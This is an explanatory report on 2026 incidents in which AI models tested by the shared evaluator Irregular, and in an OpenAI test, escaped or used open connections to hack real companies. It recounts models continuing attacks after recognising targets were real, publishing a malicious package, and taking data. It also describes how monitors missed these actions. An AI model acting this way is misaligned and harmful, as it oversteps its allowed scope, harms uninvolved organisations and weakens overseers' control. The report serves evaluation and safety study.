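# Incidents across AI developers that share an outside evaluator

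## Outside evaluators and how a shared test is set up

An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model built by another company, the developer. Evaluators include commercial firms, non-profits and government institutes, and they often test a model before its release, when even the developer has a limited understanding of what it can do. Rival developers may hire the same evaluator, so a mistake by the evaluator can affect all of them. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had engaged in hacking during security tests overseen by the Israeli firm Irregular, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular had meant to seal the tests off from the internet, but a setup error left a connection open.

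### Why rivals hire the same evaluator

Developers test their own models, but a company that checks its own safety claims may find what it hopes to find. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessment as a guard against this "self-confirmation" and against blind spots. OpenAI has used outside evaluators since GPT-4, and those who examined GPT-5 looked at offensive hacking, planning biology lab work, and deception, among other things. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that partners also offer more varied scenarios than the company could build alone.

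Few organisations can do the most demanding evaluations. A serious hacking test needs people who know how real intruders operate, a realistic network for the model to attack, secure handling of an unreleased model and a lot of computing power. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it set a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and found that the model was still improving at that limit. OpenAI faced a similar shortage when it tested how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if somebody retrained it for harm. It asked outsiders only to review its method, because few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure for such experiments.

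These costs are a reason to share tests. An evaluator that has built a difficult scenario can run the next customer's model through it for little more than the price of the computing, and can compare models on the same tasks. Irregular works this way. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, described a single operating environment that runs many models from several developers at once, sometimes in hundreds of copies each. According to the same article, the environment saves developers the hundreds of security staff that manual testing would need. That figure is the journalist's and has no calculation behind it, but it is plausible that the environment reduces the staff needed.

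### A test from order to report

A test begins with a request and a contract. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked Irregular to test how the model handled offensive cybersecurity tasks, and Irregular used its own set of challenges. Outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI and need its approval before they publish. OpenAI offers all of them payment, in money or free use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI states that no payment depends on the result.

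The developer then gives the evaluator access to an early version of the model, often with some of the protections against misuse switched off. A publicly released model is trained to refuse certain requests, separate programs called classifiers screen for misuse, and the developer monitors use. A test of raw ability has to get past these protections, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. In the tests at Irregular that later went wrong, Anthropic had left out the classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept the model's safety training. Some tests go further and use a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones.

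Testing without the usual safeguards makes the evaluation environment matter more. The environment consists of the machines, network, fictional targets and tools the model works with, and it becomes the main thing preventing the model from reaching other people's computers. Anthropic accepts that such testing is safe only when the environment contains the model properly.

The evaluator usually supplies the environment. It writes a scenario, invents a company for the model to attack and builds the company's machines. Irregular normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The evaluator must also decide whether the model may use the internet. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations run without internet access. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes necessary, because real attackers use the internet and a test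 without it can understate the danger. This is a reasonable argument, but allowing access in some tests means the setting varies, and people have to get it right each time.

A written prompt gives the model its task, describes its surroundings, and may set limits. OpenAI (2026) reported that the prompt in one UK AISI test identified the networks the model could attack and named several systems it could not. Anthropic's prompt for the tests at Irregular described a simulation without internet access and put no limits on where the model could search. A model has little else to go on at the start, so if the prompt is wrong about the network, the model begins with a false picture and can correct it only from what it finds during the test.

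Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, a format that human security specialists also use for training and competition. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, on a simulated machine, and the model must break in and retrieve it. Suppose the target is a fictional bakery with two computers. The model starts on one of them. The other runs the bakery's order system and holds a text file containing the flag, SOURDOUGH-41. The model finds the order system's login page and gets in with the software's default password, which the baker never changed. It opens the file, reports SOURDOUGH-41 and passes. It would also have passed if it had found the password in an old note on the first computer. Anthropic stresses that its exercises prescribe no particular method. The first set it used, in February 2025, was Cybench, which has 40 such challenges.

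A run is one attempt by one model at one task. In each turn, the model writes out some reasoning and issues a command, and the environment returns a reply. Longer scenarios last hundreds of turns. The transcript is the record of the whole run. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a program can do the basic scoring by checking whether the model reported the right text. Other scores take more judgement. For example, Irregular sometimes gives a model an impossible task and grades the techniques it tries, according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express.

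A single run is weak evidence of a model's ability, because the same model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, OpenAI's model solved 7 of 11 long scenarios at least once, but its average success rate across attempts was 28%. It also solved 19 of 197 harder challenges, which use current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. For that set, Irregular reports the success rate with whichever supporting software worked best for the model, so the figures lean towards its best performance. They also come from tests without the cyber protections that OpenAI adds on release, and Irregular warns against using them to measure how far people could misuse the finished product.

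The evaluator analyses the scores and recommends safeguards. The developer may then include a summary in the system card, the report it publishes with a new model. Irregular's work on GPT-5 takes up pages 31 to 34 of that model's card. Irregular also publishes some assessments itself, such as *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which came out on the day of the model's release. The public mostly sees totals, a few case studies and a judgement about risk. OpenAI's standard terms class the output of unreleased models as confidential, which covers most of what a transcript from a pre-release test would contain.

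### Irregular, METR and the UK AI Security Institute

Irregular is based in Tel Aviv. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in new funding led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). Irregular said in *Introducing Frontier AI Security* that it then had millions of dollars in annual revenue, and it listed work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government. The New York Times reported roughly 45 employees in 2026, and Nevo later told Globes there were 50.

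Irregular runs a lot of tests for a firm of its size. Before a release, it typically runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and on at least one older or comparable model as a baseline. This usually takes 48 to 72 hours, although the New York Times article gives it as days or weeks, depending on the model and the test. Even 2,000 runs in 72 hours would mean a finished run about every two minutes, and the longer runs take hundreds of turns each. Nobody can read that output closely as it arrives. Software can help, but the usual signs of trouble don't, because a model in a hacking test is supposed to look like an attacker. Irregular complains that existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate activity.

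METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit funded mostly by donations. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, and it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of the leading ones, though the companies do give it a significant amount of free model use. Publishing evidence is part of its stated mission. Developers don't control METR's budget, but it still depends on them for access to unreleased models, and that access can come with conditions. OpenAI lists METR's report on GPT-5 among the works it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy before publication.

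The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government, which pays for its staff and simulated networks. The institute also helps fund METR. It publishes results on named models and reports the weaknesses of its own method. For example, it noted that the networks Claude Mythos Preview attacked had no active defenders, which made them easier targets than many real networks. When one of its tests went wrong in July 2026, the institute published an account that included the number of runs and the models involved.

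These arrangements affect who learns of a fault, but none of them makes an environment secure. A commercial evaluator answers first to its customers, which are also the companies with the most to lose from bad news about a model.

### Misconfiguration, sandbox escape and out-of-scope action

Reports of the 2026 incidents often say that a model "broke out" of a test. The phrase covers events with different causes and remedies.

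In the cases at Irregular, the misconfiguration, or setup error, was an open internet connection in an environment that should have had none, and the models used it. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic's models "broke out" of their environment, whereas Anthropic says they used an open path and made no deliberate attempt to escape. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder description. But OpenAI gives the same explanation for its own models' conduct at Irregular, and Lahav told Bloomberg that the configuration was at fault and that the models had not subverted any safeguards. Lahav's account is easier to believe because he was admitting his own firm's error.

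A sandbox is an environment closed off from other systems. A sandbox escape requires a barrier that was in place and a model that defeated it. The clearest example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an intermediary program inside OpenAI's network. In a post of 21 July and its later updates, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that program, then moved through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took solutions from a production database. Axios'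 *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also described the incident as a sandbox escape.

The Hugging Face incident happened in OpenAI's own environment, during OpenAI's own test, and Irregular had no part in it. Some press accounts confuse it with the incident at Irregular. The New York Times article opens with an OpenAI model that had "gone rogue and hacked another company" and then names Irregular as the firm common to all the incidents. Many readers would assume the hacked company was Hugging Face, by far the better known case, and the article separates the two incidents only much further down. Lahav told Globes that his firm, Irregular, was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also treats the two as separate, though it would have had every reason to share the blame with a contractor.

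An out-of-scope action is an action against a system that the test was not meant to touch. It can follow a misconfiguration or an escape, but it can also happen when the environment works as its builders intended, as it did in UK AISI's incident. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. UK AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt named the target networks but did not spell out how the models could use the wider internet. According to OpenAI, the institute considers this a possible contributing cause.

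Each of these cases needs a different remedy. Evaluators can find and close an accidentally open connection by checking the network before a test, and Lahav says Irregular fixed its error within a day. Such a check would not have revealed the flaw that OpenAI's models exploited, because nobody knew it existed. When the connection is open on purpose, safety depends on clear limits in the prompt, technical restrictions on what the model can reach, and someone watching the run closely enough to stop it.

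## The incidents at Irregular in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have published very different amounts about what their models did at Irregular. Anthropic released two long posts and the transcript of one run. OpenAI wrote a few paragraphs about its case in a post on outside testing, and Meta and Google made short statements to journalists. Anthropic's models look the worst in these accounts, but that may only be because Anthropic has published the most.

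### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July, after searching 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations. In September, it added a fourth, from transcripts that the first search had missed. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as serious. Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter picked out, so this result depends partly on how well one Claude model recognises misconduct by another.

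The four incidents cover seven runs. In each run, a single copy of the model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

In the earliest incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. This made the exercise impossible. The model tried to end it, but the command for giving up didn't work because of an error in Anthropic's software. The model tried to give up seven more times.

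In between, the model kept looking for ways to reach the target. It found a route to the internet and came upon a machine belonging to an outside party. A file there contained a password that gave the model administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget. In its written reasoning, the model almost always treated the outside machines as part of the exercise. At one point it raised the possibility that they were unrelated, but it carried on.

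In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had done the most serious damage in the three incidents it then knew about. The model had to find the name of a particular user of a made-up company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else the company might own and found a real business with almost the same name, whose web application was on the open internet. Within about 50 actions, it had downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users. It went on to read their data and chat histories, and it deleted one user's account. It stopped when the application no longer responded.

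In three other runs of the same test, the model attacked the same company in much the same way, though less aggressively. Across the four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack. It reasoned that the company must belong to the exercise because the name matched and the model could reach the site from the exercise network.

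Claude Mythos 5 caused damage without targeting a real organisation. In the fictional company's files, it found a document showing that someone there regularly installed a particular package from PyPI, the public library from which most programmers download Python code. The package did not exist, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and many email providers required a phone number. It tried and failed to find money to pay for a number, then found a free provider that required less information.

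The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages on isolated machines to check them for malware. One of these scanners leaked its owner's credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. This is the only break-in Anthropic reports among these companies. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

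Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that the protection on PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic has since questioned how genuine that conclusion was.

The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model that Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5. Partway through the run, the environment shut down the target machine, as it did automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine and ended up on the internet. It tested whether this internet was real and decided that it was a sealed replica. One passage of its reasoning gives the date as June 2026, which is the best available evidence of when the run took place.

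The model then scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It mistook machines with addresses near its old target for those of other competitors in the exercise, and tried to enter several of them. It got into one company's systems, where it downloaded files and planted a script for controlling a machine remotely. More than 450 actions after it began attacking the neighbouring machines, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

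Only the Opus 4.7 runs involved a name match, so a better choice of name could have prevented at most four of the seven runs. In the other three, the models reached outside organisations by other routes. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, the first two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. This suggests that a developer or evaluator can't rely on an affected organisation to report an intrusion.

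### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI reported one affected website, whose domain happened to match the name of the fictional target. A model attacked the real website through what appeared to be a basic security weakness, and also found and used credentials for the site. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data but had not finished its audit.

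OpenAI didn't identify the model, date the test or give the number of runs. It wrote that the model mistook the site for part of the simulation, but it published no part of the transcript to support this, so the claim calls for some caution. Anthropic said much the same about its models in July, and in September it regretted making such strong claims about what they believed.

Meta confirmed its incident in early August. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving "one of our models" internet access. The model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

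Citing people familiar with the incident, the technology news outlet The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the other company's internal environment. Other outlets repeated this reporting, including Hindustan Times in *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. If the sources are right, the model did more than view the company's systems, but Meta doesn't address this in its quoted statements. Meta promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts" but does not appear to have published one by early October.

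Google confirmed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The Wall Street Journal reported the story first, and Bloomberg reported Google's confirmation the same day. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) relays the Journal's description of the test, in which Gemini had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In one case, the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two, it found credentials in a public code repository and used them to get into other systems.

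Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* explains that the model found those credentials by searching the web for the fictional company's name, which led it to login details belonging to other companies. A name match can therefore lead a model to organisations that don't share the name. Irregular could have checked the invented name against every existing company without considering those two.

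Google has not identified the three companies. The text of Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* contains nothing to support the headline's description of them as AI companies. Google told all three what had happened and alerted US federal authorities, according to Origo's *Elszabadult a Google mesterséges intelligenciája, három valódi céget is feltört* (2026). Google did not say which version of Gemini was involved, only that it wasn't the newest.

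Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president for security engineering, gave the company's fullest explanation to The Guardian. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* reports her as saying that the model used public information and guessed login details to enter sites it took to be part of the test, and that it stopped in all three cases. Google argues that the incidents were not misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, because Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google also says that the companies suffered no harm.

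Even by Google's account, Gemini stopped only after it had gained access. Anthropic's research model also stopped on its own, but only after copying files and leaving a script behind. Google has published no transcript of what Gemini did inside each system, so outsiders have only the company's statement that nothing was damaged.

| Developer | Model | Date of runs | What it reached | Did it notice the target was real? | What it did then | Source |
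|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January 2026 | An outside party's machine, including one person's personal information | Raised the possibility at one point | Continued until its token budget ran out | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | April 2026 or later; exact dates unknown | Web application and user data of a company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Yes, in all four runs | Continued | Anthropic; Anthropic |
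| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later; exact date unknown | 15 systems that ran its package, and one security company's database | Considered it, then concluded that the internet was simulated | Continued until the session timed out | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Probably June 2026 | One company's systems | Yes, late in the run | Stopped | Anthropic; Anthropic |
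| OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | One website whose domain matched the fictional target's name | Not at first, according to OpenAI; later unknown | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, according to The Information | Unknown | A third-party service | Unknown | Unknown | Deccan Chronicle; Hindustan Times |
| Google | Gemini, version unknown | May 2026 | Systems of three companies | Yes, after entering, according to Google | Stopped, according to Google | Sabin; Engadget |

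### The invented company with a real address

Irregular's own account focuses on one scenario, designed to test whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data in a live database. The model had to explore the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular and its partners considered this threat realistic and therefore worth testing.

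Irregular's engineers invented a name for the simulated company. The firm checked for real domains with the same name but missed one because it was not widely known. The model's instructions included the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. Models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful they targeted the real domain, although they were not instructed to.

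The mistake needed both an environment that wasn't sealed and an invented company name that a real company used. Suppose an evaluator invents a bakery called Hartwell Loaves, unaware that a real bakery trades online under that name. A model that can't get into the simulated order system searches for the name and finds the real bakery's login page. It guesses the password and sees a list of customers' orders, which is what it would expect to find in the exercise. The model would not have found the real bakery if the environment had been sealed or if the evaluator had chosen a name nobody used.

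The models that reached the real domain exploited weaknesses, extracted credentials and got into a live production database. Irregular says the domain lacked several common security practices and was therefore easy for most leading models to break into. One model also went to a different site with a somewhat similar name, where it found publicly posted credentials.

Irregular says these incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Anthropic first counted six affected runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That is consistent with Irregular's figure, although Anthropic's total may include tests that Irregular had no part in. The timing is also consistent in the run that Anthropic examined most closely, where Opus 4.7 found the real company only after about 1,800 actions.

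Irregular also says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. Its customers are the developers, so this statement doesn't cover the organisations that the models attacked. The known harm to those organisations includes stolen credentials, copied user data and a deleted account.

Irregular's account leaves out most of what Anthropic described. It says little about the malicious package or the two incidents in which a model searched for a target it could no longer reach. Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. The two companies may be using "scenario" differently, and the number of scenarios doesn't settle whether there was one fault or several. Either way, the name match explains only some of the incidents.

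### Did several developers' models attack the same company?

No developer has named the company it affected, so outsiders can't compare names to check whether the incidents affected the same one. Irregular comes closest to answering that question. It wrote that "different models" targeted the real domain, and that this specific incident involved "a few of our customers". It identified the case as the first incident in Anthropic's July post, the one involving Opus 4.7.

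Anthropic reports only one Claude model in that incident, Opus 4.7, so any other models that broke into the company probably came from other developers. Irregular's word "targeted" could include failed attempts, perhaps by another Claude model, but that reading doesn't explain why the incident involved several customers.

OpenAI's description fits Anthropic's account well. OpenAI's model attacked a website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, got in through a basic weakness and used credentials it found. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers "from the same testing environment". But OpenAI does not say that its model and Anthropic's attacked the same site.

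Google's case is harder to match to the other accounts. The company whose password Gemini guessed had the same name as the fictional target, so it could well be the company that Opus 4.7 attacked. Irregular describes a model that found public credentials on a similarly named site, which resembles Gemini's other two break-ins, but Irregular mentions one such instance and Google mentions two.

There are almost no details of Meta's case to compare. Hindustan Times reported that Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. That could mean Meta's model attacked the same company, or only that it used the same open connection.

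Opus 4.7 also found accounts in the real company's system with names such as "ctf@example.com" ("CTF" is short for capture-the-flag). Anthropic suspects that other AI instances left them. The accounts might have come from another developer's model, but they could equally have come from Anthropic's own earlier runs, because it ran the same test four times against the same company.

On this evidence, models from at least two developers very probably attacked the same company, and Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely pair. This conclusion relies mainly on Irregular's account. Irregular can see all its customers' tests and has no obvious reason to invent a shared victim, but it has an interest in presenting the incidents as one problem that it has already fixed.

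Anthropic reports four harmed organisations, Google three, and OpenAI and Meta one each, for a total of nine. The total falls to six if the company that Opus 4.7 attacked is also the one whose password Gemini guessed and the one that runs both the website in OpenAI's report and the third-party service in Meta's. Neither total includes the other security companies whose scanners ran the Mythos 5 package.

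There may also be affected developers that the public doesn't know about. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the firm had informed all "relevant labs", but did not say how many there were. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and news coverage up to early October does not appear to add a fifth. At least some of Anthropic's incidents happened before May, the month Constantin gives. They go back to April and, in one case, to January, and Anthropic missed the January incident the first time it looked. Any other customer checking whether its models reached the internet would therefore need to search runs from at least as far back as January.

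## How one test environment can produce incidents at several developers

The break-ins in the Irregular incidents required several conditions besides an open internet connection. Most of those conditions came with the test, so they applied to any developer whose model took it.

### From an open connection to a break-in

Anthropic is the only developer that has published enough to trace these conditions case by case.

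| Model | How it got online | Why it looked beyond the simulated target | Why the outside system seemed to belong to the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its starting environment had a direct connection | About 1,800 actions had failed to produce the flag | Its name nearly matched the fictional company's |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found credentials during the exercise that gave it access | It wanted the target to install a malicious package | The fictional company's instructions told staff to install that package from PyPI |
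| Internal research model | It went through the target machines, which had a connection | The environment had shut the target down | Its network address was close to the target's |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It used the same route as the research model | It had broken the target by accident | The machines had all started at the same time, as if someone had set them up for the exercise |

The models got online in three different ways. Mythos 5 did it almost at once, by the 30th of its roughly 1,880 actions.

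Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were then both falsely told in the prompt that they had no internet access. A model that believes this needs another explanation for every website it reaches. Mythos 5 concluded that it was using a staged copy of the internet. Anthropic explained in July that the model didn't recognise the real authorities that certify secure connections, and that it took the date on the machines, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model, so the true date can look invented.

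The false statement seems to have affected the two Opus models less. Both assumed that anything they could reach was part of the exercise, but neither dismissed the internet as a simulation.

They could assume this because the prompts did not list which systems were in scope. Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet, and its later experiments partly support this. Its researchers replayed part of the Opus 4.7 run from the point where the model had found the real website. The model accessed the site in about 69% of unaltered replays. The figure fell to about 23% when the site had a banner prohibiting access, and to zero with a firm note from the operator.

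Timing also matters, though. In a similar experiment with Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a reminder of the limits stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came right before the model's next step, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Limits at the top of a prompt might therefore become less effective over hundreds of turns. But they might also work better than these figures suggest, because the researchers added the reminder when the model was already set on its plan.

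A model that is making progress on the simulated target has little reason to look elsewhere. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model had run out of ways to make progress. The research model was stuck because the environment had shut down its target. Anthropic replayed that run with an added instruction that let the model abandon an impossible task without penalty, and the model did so every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Mythos 5 doesn't fit this pattern, since its target was still running and it went online to attack that target indirectly.

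Next, the model had to see a connection between an outside system and its task. A shared name is the most obvious connection, and it explains the website in OpenAI's case and one of Google's three companies. But the table shows much weaker connections were enough. A model that has no other leads and believes the answer must be within reach may treat a coincidence as a clue.

Finally, nobody noticed the incidents in time. Irregular had difficulty because a real attack looks much like a simulated one, and Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring tools confirm this. When Anthropic ran the classifiers that protect its released models over the transcripts of its first three incidents, each classifier raised an alarm within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The classifiers also flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including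 many from before the model reached the internet, so their alarms couldn't show when the target had become real.

Another of Anthropic's monitors, which uses a Claude model to read the transcript, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When that reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

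Network traffic is easier to interpret. In an environment that should be sealed, any successful connection to a public address is a fault, whether or not the model is attacking anything. Monitoring traffic can help even when internet access is intended. According to OpenAI, UK AISI discovered its incident three days after the evaluation began, when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic accepts that checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the fault at Irregular sooner.

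### What each new customer inherits

When an evaluator reuses an environment for another customer, it changes the model but keeps most of the rest, including the open connection, the fictional company's name, and the timer that shuts down the target after 24 hours. The prompt may carry over too, although the public accounts don't establish who first wrote that there was no internet access. Anthropic calls the prompt its own, and OpenAI doesn't say who wrote it.

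Differences between the customers' models could still have protected some customers, but the models probably differed little in their ability to break into the site. It belonged to a real company whose name Irregular had used by mistake, and it was an easy target for most leading models. If the site had been well defended, perhaps only the strongest model would have got in, and only one developer would have had an incident to report.

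A reused scenario also becomes riskier as it ages. An engineer may invent a name that nobody is using, and a real business may have it a year later. Irregular now says that evaluators should check names again before each run, because people constantly register new domains.

Reliability engineers usually call this kind of problem "common-cause failure". Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both generators will fail together one time in ten thousand. But if they are in the same basement, one flood can stop both, and the hospital has much less protection than that calculation suggests. Like the basement, a test environment that several developers use is a shared cause of failure.

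### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose four developers each have a 4.5% chance of an incident during a certain period. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four have one is

0.045 × 0.045 × 0.045 × 0.045 ≈ 0.000004,

or about 4 in a million.

Now suppose that the four use the same environment. There is a 5% chance that it contains a serious fault, and if it does, each developer has a 90% chance of an incident. Without the fault, nothing happens. Each developer's own risk is still 4.5%, because 5% of 90% is 4.5%. But the probability that all four have an incident is now

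0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.033,

or about 3.3%. That is 8,000 times as likely as before, although no single developer has become any less safe.

Sharing a test environment also lowers the chance that at least one of the four developers has an incident, from about 17% with independent risks to about 5%. The developers have fewer bad periods, but in a bad one nearly all of them have incidents, so the public suddenly sees several at once.

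A shared cause can account for most of the chance that all the developers have incidents, even when it adds little to each developer's risk. Suppose the fault has a 0.5% chance of occurring and contributes about a tenth of each developer's 4.5% risk, with the rest independent. All four would still have incidents at least 0.33% of the time, about 800 times as often as if their risks were fully independent.

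These percentages are invented, and nobody outside Irregular has the information to replace them with real ones. The 90% may be too high, because Irregular has not said how many customers used the faulty environment without an incident, and the public hears only about those that had one.

The same reasoning affects how much anyone can learn from four incidents. Statisticians measure how closely two outcomes move together with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 when the outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they always match. If every pair among n observations has correlation ρ, the effective number of independent observations is

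n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If each pair of measurements has a positive correlation ρ, that variance rises to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the number of independent measurements whose average would have the same variance.

At a correlation of 0.8, four developers count as 4/3.4, or about 1.2, independent observations. In the example with the 5% fault, the correlation is about 0.9, which gives 1.1. Adding developers would barely raise the number, since at a correlation of 0.8 even a hundred in the same environment would count as fewer than 1.25 independent observations.

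The cases at Irregular's four customers therefore provide little more evidence than one case would about how often evaluators leave a test environment open. The common cause does not reduce the harm, since each affected organisation had an intruder in its systems.

### One in ten thousand runs

Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 advanced simulations sounds reassuring, but it has to be set against the number of simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs is

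1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

If one run in 10,000 produces an incident, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 runs is about 39%. If four customers have 10,000 runs each, the chance that at least one of them has an incident is about 98%. These results are upper limits because Irregular says "fewer than" one run in 10,000 is affected. Anthropic's first count, six affected runs in 141,006, implies a chance of about 35% of at least one incident in 10,000 runs. Since Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, an incident that is very rare in any one run can still be likely over a few releases.

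The calculation assumes that incidents were spread evenly across the runs, but the evidence suggests they weren't. Four of Anthropic's seven affected runs came from the same test and reached the same company. When incidents cluster like this, more batches of tests have none and a few have several, so the 63% figure is probably too high for an average batch.

Clustering also means some scenarios were much more dangerous than the overall rate implies. If one scenario made up 1 in 50 of the advanced simulations and produced all of the incidents, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a rate of 1 in 200 for that scenario. Irregular has not published rates by scenario, although it has the records to calculate them.

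The low rate also limits what spot checks can achieve. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, a reviewer who reads 100 of those transcripts at random has a 1% chance of finding it. A reviewer would do better to check a few runs from every scenario for signs of a live connection, which is much easier to find than the incident because it may be open in many runs where the model never attacks anything.

### One issue or several?

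Irregular says that all the incidents its customers disclosed were the same issue, which it traces to a single scenario in its post. When Google's case became public, an Irregular spokesperson said it "does not represent a materially separate incident", according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were the same issue, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Business Times as *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

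Constantin accepts the claim and argues that it changes the meaning of the events. If four developers had lost control of four models, the events would be evidence of what AI can do, but a single badly configured environment is a supplier management problem.

"Issue" could mean a scenario, a network fault or a way of working. Each meaning gives a different number, so whether the claim is right depends on which meaning applies.

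If the unit is a scenario, Irregular's claim conflicts with Anthropic's count of three scenarios for its first three incidents. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in a different challenge, which SecurityWeek says Irregular also built, so Anthropic's incidents alone involve four scenarios. OpenAI's incident and Google's name match may belong to the same scenario as the Opus 4.7 runs, in which case they would not add to the total.

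It is less clear which tests led to Google's other two break-ins. Antena 3, citing The Guardian, reports that they happened in two other tests. But Google's explanation, that Gemini searched the web for the fictional company's name, would also be consistent with further runs of the same scenario. Meta has published too little to show which test its case came from.

Irregular's post is also inconsistent on this point. Its summary mentions a single scenario, but the main text refers to "most of the issues we've discovered" and says it will focus on one evaluation. The summary may describe only the name match.

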